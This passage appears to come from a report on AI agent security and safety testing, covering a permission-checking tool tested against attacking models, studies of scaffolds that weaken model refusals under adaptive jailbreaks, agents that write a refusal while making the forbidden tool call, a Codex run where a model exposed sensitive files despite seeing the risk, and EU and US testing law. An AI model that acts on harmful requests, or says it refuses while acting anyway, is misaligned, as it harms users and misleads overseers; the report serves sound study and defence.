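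Mellafe Zuvic also built a check called ScopeGate, which compares every call with rules that the operator wrote and the model can't change. It rejects unlisted tools, unapproved recipients, excessive amounts and any request that causes an error. For some tools it also requires a key that prevents the same action from running twice. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get past it and all 29 unauthorised requests from an attacking model that learned why each earlier request had failed. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate requests. However, the same person designed ScopeGate and the tests, and 40 rounds with one attacking model is a small trial. Although the check is short, an early version missed a case: it let through a payment whose amount was "NaN" ("not a number"), because checking whether NaN exceeds a limit always returns false.

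*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) studies agents that pass tasks and permissions to one another, and reaches the same conclusion about LangChain and LangGraph by a different method.

It is debatable whether the missing check is a flaw in the frameworks. Mellafe Zuvic claims no CVE and says the frameworks are designed to leave permission to the integrator. LangChain's developers can't know which accounts a shop has approved, so only the shop can write the rules. But the developers could make the framework refuse payments until the shop has written them. The same kind of check would have stopped Unit 42's request for another customer's transaction if the integrator had supplied a list of the transactions each customer may see.

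### Flawed packages in complete agent tasks

The CrewAI case shows how a flaw in an old library can reach an agent. In *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied what known flaws in open-source software (OSS) do when an agent is working. They began with 52 cases from 49 projects. For each, they prepared a task and an environment that met the conditions for the flaw, ran the whole task, and traced what happened.

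In 51 cases, the flaw had a real effect on security, such as reading a file outside the permitted folder. In 32 of these, the effect was recognisable in text that the model reads. In another 15, it reached the tool's return path, but the scaffold removed or lost it before the model saw it. In the other four, it never appeared in the tool's result.

An effect that reaches the model can expose a password to the company that runs the model, or influence what the agent does next. Effects that don't reach the model can be just as serious. If a tool saves a file in the wrong place and reports success, neither the model nor a person reading the transcript has reason to suspect a problem.

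Ji and colleagues then built a tool, OSCAR, to do this analysis automatically:

1. It reads the public description of a flaw and its fix, to establish when the flaw occurs and what the fix prevents.
2. It runs the same agent task with the vulnerable package and with the fixed one, and keeps everything else the same.
3. It compares the two runs and keeps only the differences that match what the fix was supposed to change.
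4. It follows the effect through the tool's result and the scaffold to the text that the model receives.

In one example, a file-reading tool receives a path outside its folder. The old version opens the file, and a marker phrase from it appears in the model's input. The fixed version rejects the path, so the flaw must have caused the leak.

The researchers tested OSCAR on 50 new cases, of which 28 had a real effect. It identified 27 of them and raised one false alarm. A reachability check, the test SAP applies to ordinary software, flagged all 28 but also 16 of the 22 cases without an effect. OSCAR raised five false alarms when it did not run the fixed version.

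### Why 51 out of 52 is not a natural rate

It would be wrong to conclude that 98% of known flaws in agents' packages cause harm. Ji and colleagues deliberately created the conditions for each flaw, and they state that the study doesn't estimate how often this happens in normal use. If *T* means that a task meets a flaw's conditions, and *E* means that the flaw then has an effect, the natural rate is

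Pr(*E*) = Pr(*T*) × Pr(*E* | *T*).

The study provides evidence only about the last term. If one task in 10,000 met the conditions by chance, a flaw that took effect in 51 of 52 such tasks would take effect in about one in 10,200 of all tasks. But an attacker who can influence the task will try to create the conditions, so a low natural rate is little protection against attack.

The researchers also examined five existing agents, including PraisonAI, as part of an automated research system. A scan of 5,941 dependency entries found packages affected by 303 CVEs. The team checked which vulnerable functions the agents could reach in normal use and kept 25 agent-flaw pairs. OSCAR confirmed an effect in nine of them. In three of these nine, a flaw in Requests, a common Python library for web connections, made the agent send a saved credential to the wrong server, and the credential then appeared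 in the text sent to the model.

Those nine cases involved only five flaws, because some of the agents shared vulnerable packages. They also can't be used to estimate how often the flaws would be triggered in ordinary use. The tasks followed the agents' documentation, but the researchers chose settings that would trigger the flaws, such as an output path outside the permitted folder. OSCAR had too little evidence to classify some of the other 16 combinations, so they can't all be counted as harmless.

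### What each party can find by testing

Unit 42 chose nine attacks to demonstrate, while Check Point reported what it had found after a year of searching, so we can't use their numbers to determine whether frameworks or integrators are responsible for more failures. Both are responsible for some, and different tests reveal each kind.

LangGraph's maintainers could have found the SQL flaw without knowing anything about the applications built on their framework. But they would have had to test every storage option, since tests of LangChain's hosted service would not have run the SQLite code. An integrator needs to test only its own configuration. It can ignore the flaw if it uses PostgreSQL, but with SQLite it might find the flaw only by treating the name of a search field as hostile input.

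LangGraph's maintainers cannot test whether a particular shop's refund tool pays the right customer, or whether someone has given the code interpreter access to a folder of passwords, because only the integrator has the customer records and the server.

Some failures appear only when a framework and an application are combined. The LangGraph attack required both flawed storage code and an application that let users control the filter. The maintainers judged the loading flaw by itself and saw no practical attack, while an integrator could reasonably have assumed that the framework handled search fields safely. Someone has to test the finished application with the exact framework version it uses to find such failures, and test it again after an update. After Check Point's report, for example, Microsoft replaced Agent Framework's method of loading saved states, so an integrator's earlier tests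 of that feature no longer apply.

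## Tests of agents' behaviour and what product makers publish about them

Security tests show whether an attacker can break into an agent, but a safety review also has to cover how the agent behaves. Model developers test whether their models refuse harmful requests, and a company that builds an agent may want to rely on those results. Several research teams have checked whether the results hold inside a scaffold by keeping the model the same and changing the software around it. The effect ranged from none to very large, depending on the scaffold and the model.

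### One model in five research scaffolds

Kumar and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained to refuse harmful requests in chat often carried them out as browser agents. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that models also refused less often on all four benchmarks when they could search Wikipedia or the web. Safety instructions in the prompt did not fully restore the refusals.

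In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested newer models in five scaffolds that researchers had built for chemistry and biology. They sent each model, with and without a scaffold, the same 50 requests for ways to make a compound more harmful, for instance more toxic. In the direct test, they submitted each request three times as written. In the adaptive test, an automated attack reworded each request based on the model's earlier answers.

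| Scaffold | Direct test, GPT-5.2: requests with a harmful answer | Direct test, GPT-5.2: average refusal rate | Adaptive test, GPT-5.5: requests with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 98.7% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 82.0% | 60% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 84.0% | 60% |
| Biomni | 24% | 78.0% | 56% |
| STELLA | 2% | 95.3% | 54% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 18.7% | 38% |

A request counts in the first column of results if at least one of its three answers was harmful, so the first two columns can add up to more than 100%.

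The newest of the four models, GPT-6-Luna, did better. In the direct test, no scaffold raised its rate above the 4% it had without one, but in the adaptive test, scaffolds raised it from 2% to between 8% and 30%. Scaffolds occasionally lowered a model's rate. CACTUS, for example, cut GPT-5.2's rate in the adaptive test from 56% to 36%.

It is unclear which part of a scaffold weakens refusals. Disabling STELLA's external tools or Biomni's tools changed GPT-5.5's rate in the adaptive test by four points or less, so tool access is probably not the main cause in those two scaffolds. It is also uncertain how severe the harm is, because GPT-5.5, one of the four models tested, judged all the answers, and no chemist checked whether they would work. DrugAgent with GPT-5.2 answered 28% of a set of hard science questions correctly, while GPT-5.2 alone answered 62%, so some of DrugAgent's harmful answers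 may have been wrong.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Even a very simple scaffold can weaken refusals. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matching requests in chat and with tools, such as one that changes a student's grade. The scaffold only offered the tools and had no planning or memory. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools.

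Command R 7B had the lowest figure, partly because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe. Instructions that stressed safety helped all five models, but unevenly. They cut the figure from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

The tool versions of the requests named the tools to use, so the difference may be partly due to the wording rather than the scaffold. Gupta and colleagues also found that a pattern of activity inside the models associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it prevented some unsafe calls, mostly because the model then called no tool at all.

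Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that all six models they tested sometimes wrote a refusal while making the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the prompt stressed safety. A tester who read only the text would have recorded these cases as refusals.

### Instructions to keep going

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) checked what coding agents did to the systems they worked on. For example, if a task could lead an agent to leak a secret, the test checked whether the secret had reached the receiving server. Each of the 212 tasks had a harmless version, and an agent that failed the harmless version got no credit for avoiding harm. The researchers ran each task four times and counted the task as harmful if any run caused harm.

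An agent running GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in Codex, although it passed 96.2% of the matching harmless tasks in both. With Claude Opus 4.8, the harm rate varied much less, from 20.9% in Claude Code to 28.7% in mini-SWE-agent.

Feng and colleagues point to a difference in the scaffolds' instructions. Codex tells the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the request, while mini-SWE-agent does not. In one Codex run, a user asked the model Kimi-K3 to let anyone download internal support files without logging in. The model wrote that this would expose sensitive data and considered pausing, but went ahead because the scaffold had told it to work autonomously. In another run, it decided that the same instruction didn't override its judgement about safety, and stopped. These transcripts make it plausible that the instructions contributed to some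 failures, but they don't establish why GLM-5.3 did so much worse in Codex.

Mini-SWE-agent, which Feng and colleagues class as a proof of concept, had a lower rate of harm than Codex with six of the nine models that ran in both, but a higher rate than Claude Code with seven of nine. However, the researchers had switched off Claude Code's permission checks and Codex's approvals and built-in sandbox so that the agents could work unattended. The comparison therefore leaves out the main safeguards that the commercial products add, and the products might do better with those switched on.

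### Experiments that found smaller effects

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered the plan for the main experiment in advance and scored 60,112 answers from six models. The questions tested for bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A ReAct scaffold and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin Gringras had set beforehand as practically no difference.

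A third scaffold, "map-reduce", lowered the average score by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and combines the replies. This usually removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and Gringras found that changing a question's format alone could shift scores by about 5 to 20 points. Some of the apparent loss of safety may be a change in what the test measures. The direction of the effect also varied by model. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

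These results and the more alarming ones can both be true, because Gringras mostly scored answers to ordinary questions, whereas Lee and colleagues made harmful requests and Feng and colleagues set tasks in which an agent could do damage. A scaffold may have little effect on a model's opinions but a large effect on whether the model helps with something dangerous.

The choice of scaffold can also have little effect on how often an agent acts unsafely. *ClawsBench* (2026) compares four models in their developers' own scaffolds and in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Without extra instructions, three of the models had almost the same rate of unsafe actions in both. GPT-5.4's rate was 10 percentage points higher in Codex than in OpenClaw, but its task completion rate was also 29 points higher, which may partly explain the difference. With extra instructions, that gap shrank to three points, but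 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate of unsafe actions was 10 points higher in Google's Gemini CLI than in OpenClaw. *ClawsBench* attributes the Gemini difference to a "fail-open" design, in which an action can go ahead when a safety check fails.

Testing the model alone is a useful starting point, but it doesn't show whether a particular scaffold will make the model more or less safe. The integrator also has to record everything the agent does during a test, because an agent can return a correct, harmless answer after opening files it had no permission to read, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*. In their 210 tasks, most violations involved either information passed between agents or access to resources the agent had no permission to use, and longer runs had more violations.

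### Why teams acted less safely than one agent

Some products divide the work among several agents, as AutoGen was designed to do. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, all running on the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

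No program could do both. If it treats *n* of the 100 test patients, the average cost in dollars is

(4,000*n* + 500(100 − *n*)) / 100 = 500 + 35*n*.

A limit of $1,000 allows 14 treatments, but 28 of the patients had sepsis, so an agent that kept to the budget would leave at least half of them untreated. The experiment therefore measured how the agents traded safety against cost.

The team had a project manager agent, which split the job into eight parts, and eight coding agents that could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis that the team's programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. The agents' second job was to build a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this job, at three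 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team that does well on one task may therefore do badly on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. The coders tended to stick to their own parts. A team was less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it.

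The researchers then changed how the team worked. The table shows the results for the sepsis task, for all models combined. The last column gives the share of each gain that disappears after accounting for whether any agent tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
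|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead and a safety document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file. The project manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. The document didn't lead to more testing, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious in their own parts. Using both measures was the most reliable remedy. On the news recommender, they brought teams to within a few points of the single agent for every model except Opus 4.6. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

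The evidence is weaker for the explanation than for the gap. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each program's score, which may have influenced its labels. On the recommender, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

### What the makers of 30 agents published

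Customers can rarely run such experiments themselves and depend largely on what a product's maker publishes. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues recorded what was public about 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that were popular or came from major companies. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from documentation, websites, demos and papers, without testing the agents, and a second person checked every entry.

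The companies had four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, four of them with substantive comments. More developers had replied for the previous edition, and Staufer and colleagues attribute this to the academic research groups it included.

The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). Gaps were much more common in the eight safety fields, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty.

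| What Staufer and colleagues found | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Third-party testing documented | 3 |
| System card that covers the agent itself | 4 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Programme for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Known incidents or security concerns | 8 |

A system card is a developer's report on a system's risks and tests. OpenAI published one for ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and a terminal on a virtual computer. The tests it reports covered jailbreaks, false statements, fairness, cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, among other risks. Staufer and colleagues list information in all eight safety fields for only one agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, but its entry refers to a section on agentic misuse in the system card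 for a model, Opus 4.5. This may be why they count four agents with their own system cards in one place and two with dedicated ones in another.

Nearly all the agents use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and most of their makers did not develop the model. Staufer told the University of Cambridge that many developers focus on the safety of the model and disclose little about the agent built on it. The experiments with scaffolds show why that is inadequate. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents operate at "frontier levels of autonomy", and the makers of nine of those disclose no safety tests of the agent itself.

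The Index contains much less information about the scaffolds' origins. Most of the products are closed source, none of the 45 fields records which framework or research prototype a scaffold was developed from, and the selection rules exclude development frameworks such as AutoGen. So we can't use the Index to tell whether products with research origins disclose less than others.

It is also hard to say whether disclosure is improving. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found reports of safety testing by the developer for 9.0% of agents and of external testing for 7.5%. The closest figures in the new edition are 17% (5 of 30) and 10% (3 of 30). But the new edition covers fewer and more prominent products, whose makers have more resources to test and publish, so the change in selection may explain the entire rise.

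### Untested or undisclosed

The 25 agents without published safety results may include many that their makers tested. Suppose that the makers of *t* agents tested them and that a share *d* of those makers published the results. The Index tells us only that

*t* × *d* = 5.

Nobody knows *d*, the share of tested agents for which makers publish results. If it is half, makers tested 10 agents, and 20 of the 25 agents without published results are untested. If it is a fifth, they tested 25 agents, and only five of those without published results are untested.

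Some makers clearly do more than they report. HubSpot names the company that ran a penetration test (a simulated attack) on its Breeze agents, but doesn't give the method or results. Perplexity has published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety tests of its own browser agent, Comet. A company might withhold results because they would help attackers, embarrass it or expose it to lawsuits.

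On the other hand, a company with good results has a commercial reason to publish at least a summary, and every company could easily have mentioned its tests to the Index. Staufer and colleagues also found that agents with published capability scores often had no published safety results, so general secrecy about testing can't fully explain the missing safety results. These points slightly favour the view that some tests never took place, but the evidence is weak because a company may ignore a researcher's email for many reasons.

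Non-disclosure is much stronger evidence of missing accountability than of missing tests. A customer who can't see a test can't check whether it covered the right model, scaffold and settings, and can't use it to compare two products. If an agent later causes harm, outsiders can't tell whether its maker knew of the danger. These problems remain even if the company tested thoroughly.

An independent audit would be the most direct way to find out whether a company never tested its agent or tested it without disclosing that. An auditor with access to the company's files could look for test records from before the release and check which version they covered. Ordinary compliance certificates can't replace such an audit because they mostly concern data security and company procedures, and the Index does not count them as tests of an agent. Auditors would have more to examine if the law required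 companies to document their tests.

Procurement records could also show whether a product's behaviour was tested. Large customers often send security questionnaires before they buy, and some contracts require the seller to hand over test reports. If a seller wrote that it had no behavioural tests, that would settle the question for that product. These documents are usually confidential, but outsiders can sometimes get them from public bodies.

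Incident reports are useful if they describe what the maker did before release. An incident alone doesn't show that the agent was never tested, since tests can miss problems. The eight agents with known incidents or security concerns include Claude Code and ChatGPT, which are among the best documented in the Index. An investigator would have to ask which tests the maker ran, when it ran them and why they missed the problem. If a maker couldn't produce any records from before the release, it probably had no review that meets this report's definition.

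## What licences and laws say about who must test

PAL, LangChain, AutoGen and Langflow are open source. Their licences let companies build products on the code but don't guarantee that it is safe. Under European law, many of those companies will soon have duties that a licence can't remove, including carrying out and documenting a security assessment before release. The United States has no general federal law of this kind.

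### What the licences exclude

PAL has the Apache 2.0 licence, and LangChain has the MIT licence. Both let anyone copy, change and sell the software. The Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* provides the software "as is", doesn't guarantee that it is fit for any purpose, and excludes the developers' liability for "any claim, damages or other liability".

Section 7 of the *Apache License 2.0* (2004), listed by SPDX, also makes users "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work". An integrator who skips a safety review therefore can't easily blame the researchers for not having done one. But the clause only allocates risk and doesn't oblige the integrator to test anything.

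Under Section 8, contributors are not liable "to You", meaning whoever uses the rights the licence grants, except where the law requires liability, such as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. Someone whose data leaks from a finished product has usually never seen the licence, so this clause doesn't cover their claim. The MIT wording is broader, but private terms generally can't take away the rights of a person who never agreed to them. Whether that person has a claim against the researchers depends on the country's law.

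Both licences require people who pass on the code to keep its copyright notices. A company that complies will have some record of copied code, which package lists often miss. The requirement doesn't cover designs that developers rebuild from a paper, because copyright protects code, not the idea behind it.

### Which products fall under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), is the EU's main law on the security of software products. It applies to software and hardware supplied commercially in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever markets the product under their own name, even if others wrote the code.

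In July 2026, the European Commission published non-binding guidance on the Act. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance treats a company that assembles components into a new product as the manufacturer of the whole product. An integrator that sells an agent is therefore normally its manufacturer.

The guidance also excludes software that runs remotely and that people only access, such as a web application used through a browser, unless it supports the functions of a product the Act covers. The Act covers a coding agent that developers install on their laptops. It also covers the maker's cloud service if the agent needs that service to perform any of its functions. It usually doesn't cover a similar agent that people use only through a browser.

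This exclusion is large because many commercial agents are online services. The Act leaves cloud services to the NIS2 Directive, which covers cloud providers of medium size or larger, so a small start-up with a browser-only agent may fall under neither law.

The Act also concerns cybersecurity, which is only part of a safety review. If an agent deletes a customer's records by mistake, that might count as a failure to protect data, but giving bad advice or spending money foolishly probably would not.

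### The manufacturer's assessment before release

When the main rules apply, a manufacturer will have to do the following before selling a product:

1. Assess its security risks, taking into account both the intended purpose and any use that is reasonably foreseeable.
2. Exercise due diligence on components from other people, including free open-source ones.
3. Make sure that the product meets the Act's security requirements. It must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities, for example, and must be secure in its default configuration.
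4. Put the risk assessment and other evidence into technical documentation, and keep this for at least ten years.
5. Declare that the product complies and give it the CE marking, the EU's mark of conformity.

The Act requires a documented security assessment before release, but most manufacturers can do it themselves. Stricter procedures apply to certain categories, such as products whose main function is important to the security of other systems.

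The requirement for secure defaults would affect commercially owned open-source tools such as Langflow, which logs users in automatically. The reference to foreseeable use also weakens warnings such as "not for production", because a manufacturer that expects customers to ignore the warning must account for that in its risk assessment.

Regulators can demand the documentation if they give reasons, so at least for products under the Act, they will be able to tell whether a manufacturer did no review or did one and didn't publish it. Customers have no such right. They receive instructions and a declaration that the product complies, but not the test results. A manufacturer who breaks the main security duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

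After release, manufacturers must still handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time, and must test its security regularly. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, explains that manufacturers must consider whether new threats call for new tests, because repeating the same ones is not enough.

An update that changes a product's purpose or adds unforeseen security risks can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of an update that adds interfaces reachable from outside. Giving an agent a new model or new tools might also qualify if it raises the security risk in a way the original assessment didn't anticipate.

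### Due diligence on components

The Act doesn't require manufacturers to test every component themselves. Its recitals, the explanatory notes before the binding articles, list four possible checks and expect one or more of them, depending on the risk:

- whether the component has a CE marking;
- whether it receives regular security updates;
- whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it;
- whether it passes additional security tests.

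A free research scaffold normally has no CE marking, and a database search would miss unreported flaws. Additional tests would therefore be the most informative check for a component that runs code or handles customer records.

A manufacturer that does only the easier checks still takes a risk, because the binding article requires that components "do not compromise the cybersecurity of the product". As Orrick describes the guidance, the integrator doesn't have to make each open-source component comply with the Act by itself, but the finished product must comply in full.

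Manufacturers must also draw up a software bill of materials covering "at the very least the top-level dependencies". The manufacturer of a product built on CrewAI could meet that minimum with a bill that leaves out the older PDF library from which CrewAI inherited a flaw.

The Act allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes for checking the security of open-source software. Integrators, users or public bodies could pay for these checks, so volunteers wouldn't have to. In September 2026, Fermigier (2026) reported in *Cyber Resilience Act* that no such programme existed yet, and that the EU had not published any of the technical standards that will let manufacturers presume they comply.

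### Reporting flaws to maintainers and authorities

A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to whoever maintains the component, fix it in the product, and share any fix it has developed. This could help research projects, since companies that profit from their code would have to send them fixes.

According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's guidance exempts manufacturers from reporting a flaw in a component if the maintainer already knows about it, if the component no longer has a maintainer, or if the manufacturer has stopped taking updates and patches from the original project.

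Under that last exception in the guidance, a company that maintains its own copy or fork of a scaffold and finds an old flaw in it may not have to tell the original project, even though other users' versions could have the same flaw. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose fixed vulnerabilities publicly, so the original maintainers might still learn of the flaw, but only if they notice the company's announcement and recognise their own code.

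Manufacturers must also tell the authorities when attackers exploit a flaw in their product. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. If the flaw is in someone else's component, the duty applies only when attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product.

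### What open-source projects owe

Publishing free software without making money from it doesn't make someone a manufacturer under the Act, no matter who paid for the development or whether the project issues regular releases. A research group that uploads a scaffold with its paper will normally be outside the Act. Hosting the code doesn't by itself make a website responsible for it.

The law is less clear when a company gives away a framework and earns money in other ways. Orrick says that charging for the software brings it under the full rules, while merely offering separate paid support does not. Free software can also fall under those rules if its publisher uses it to make money from other products or services. For example, it is debatable whether Microsoft's paid hosting makes it the manufacturer of its free Agent Framework under the Act.

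Lighter rules apply to an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but is not its manufacturer. Stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and, to the extent that they take part in development, report exploited vulnerabilities. They have no duty to test the software before release, and authorities can't fine them under the Act.

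A steward must be a legal entity, such as a company or foundation. Heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that most open-source projects aren't backed by one. A university could be a steward if it runs a project for years for companies to use, but probably not if it publishes code once and then stops supporting it. There is little guidance for cases in between. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Commission did not clarify whether organisations that give only incidental support are exempt.

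Companies can still release unfinished software, but only for a limited testing period and with a clear notice that it doesn't comply. Under the recitals, they should also assess the risks before release. A company that sells a product for years under the label "preview" would find it hard to rely on this exception.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, which has applied in stages since 2025, covers the behaviour of AI systems as well as their security. As adopted in 2024, it exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. These exemptions don't cover a commercial product built on a research prototype.

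Open-source AI systems are exempt too, unless someone supplies them as high-risk systems, for a prohibited use, or for a use with transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

The strictest testing rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life and test it before release against measures they set in advance. These requirements come closest to covering both halves of a safety review. However, most general-purpose agents in Staufer and colleagues' index would not be high-risk in ordinary office use.

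The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each supplier of its components, in which the supplier commits to giving the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers who publish tools or components under an open-source licence are exempt, except for general-purpose AI models. A start-up that builds a recruitment agent on an open-source scaffold still has to test the whole system, but can't use this rule to make the scaffold's developers explain how it works.

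Customers can also become responsible for testing. If a company takes an agent that was not sold for a high-risk purpose and uses it to screen job applicants, the company becomes the provider under the Act and must test the agent, even though it may know less about the scaffold than anyone else in the supply chain. The original provider must cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

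The EU has postponed these duties through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as machinery, that already have their own safety laws. Until those dates, the Act's main requirement to test agents before release doesn't apply.

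A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, and whose declaration of conformity shows the necessary level of protection, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The manufacturer still has to meet the AI Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy.

### Liability for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* sets rules for who pays when a defective product causes harm. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes selling an untested product more expensive if the product causes harm, but it doesn't require anyone to test.

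The new Directive expressly treats software as a product. The text reproduced by Lexaris includes software accessed through the cloud or as a service, so browser-only agents fall under this law even though most are outside the Cyber Resilience Act. To hold the manufacturer liable, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

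Open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity is exempt. IAPP (2024), a professional association for privacy specialists, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. If a manufacturer builds a free component into a paid product, the manufacturer, not the component's unpaid author, is liable for the component's defects. The maker of a commercial component can be liable alongside the maker of the final product, as heise online's *Software providers beware* explains. A manufacturer can't use a licence or contract to exclude this liability towards the injured person.

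The Directive also lets a claimant with a plausible case ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include records of unpublished tests. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if the claimant shows that the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help someone win compensation.

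The Directive gives only natural persons a right to compensation, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows, so a business can't claim for its own losses. According to the European Parliament's summary, the Directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, but only data that people don't use for professional purposes. A leak, which is one of the most likely failures of an insecure agent, leaves the owner with the data intact. The Directive leaves leaks to data protection law and doesn't compensate people for the loss of privacy.

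Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Directives bind private companies only through national law, so if a country misses the deadline, a person injured there normally can't rely on the Directive against a manufacturer until the country adopts it.

### Standards and enforcement in the United States

American work on agent security has so far concentrated on voluntary standards. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked companies, researchers and security specialists how to develop and deploy agents securely (NIST, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, 2026).

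CAISI then launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Its three areas of work are international standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, according to CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury lists March and April 2026 deadlines for public participation. An integrator would have to follow the resulting standards only if a contract or law required it, although a court might use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

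Consumer law already applies to some integrators. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose poor security is unfair to consumers or contradicts what they promised. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, failed to fix a known flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source component, and attackers stole data about some 147 million people. In 2019, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the FTC and other authorities. After the Log4Shell flaw became public, the FTC warned companies that it would pursue those that failed to take reasonable steps against the flaw.

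These actions concern known flaws that companies left unfixed. They give integrators a reason to install updates, but they are weaker evidence that a company must search for unknown flaws before release.

Courts have also begun to apply product liability law to AI applications. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims after her son's suicide against Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot app, and Google, the alleged maker of a component. The court did not decide whether either company was liable. A claim over a data leak would be harder to bring under the same law, which generally doesn't cover purely financial losses.

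### A university scaffold, a start-up and a leak

Suppose a European university publishes a scaffold under the Apache licence, as a free research prototype. A start-up with 20 employees uses it to build a customer-service agent and begins selling the agent in January 2028. An online shop buys it. The scaffold puts users' search text directly into database commands, and an attacker exploits this to read saved conversations. In one of them, a customer named Ana had mentioned an illness when returning a product.

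The start-up's duties depend partly on how it supplies the agent. It may let the shop install the agent on the shop's own server, in which case the start-up never handles the conversations. Or it may run the agent itself as an online service that people use only through a browser.

| Law or licence | University | Start-up, installed version | Start-up, online service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache licence | Is not liable to the start-up | Bears the risk of using the scaffold | Bears the same risk |
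| Cyber Resilience Act | Owes nothing, unless it is a steward | Must assess, test, fix and report | Usually owes nothing |
| AI Act | Owes nothing | Must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | Has the same duty |
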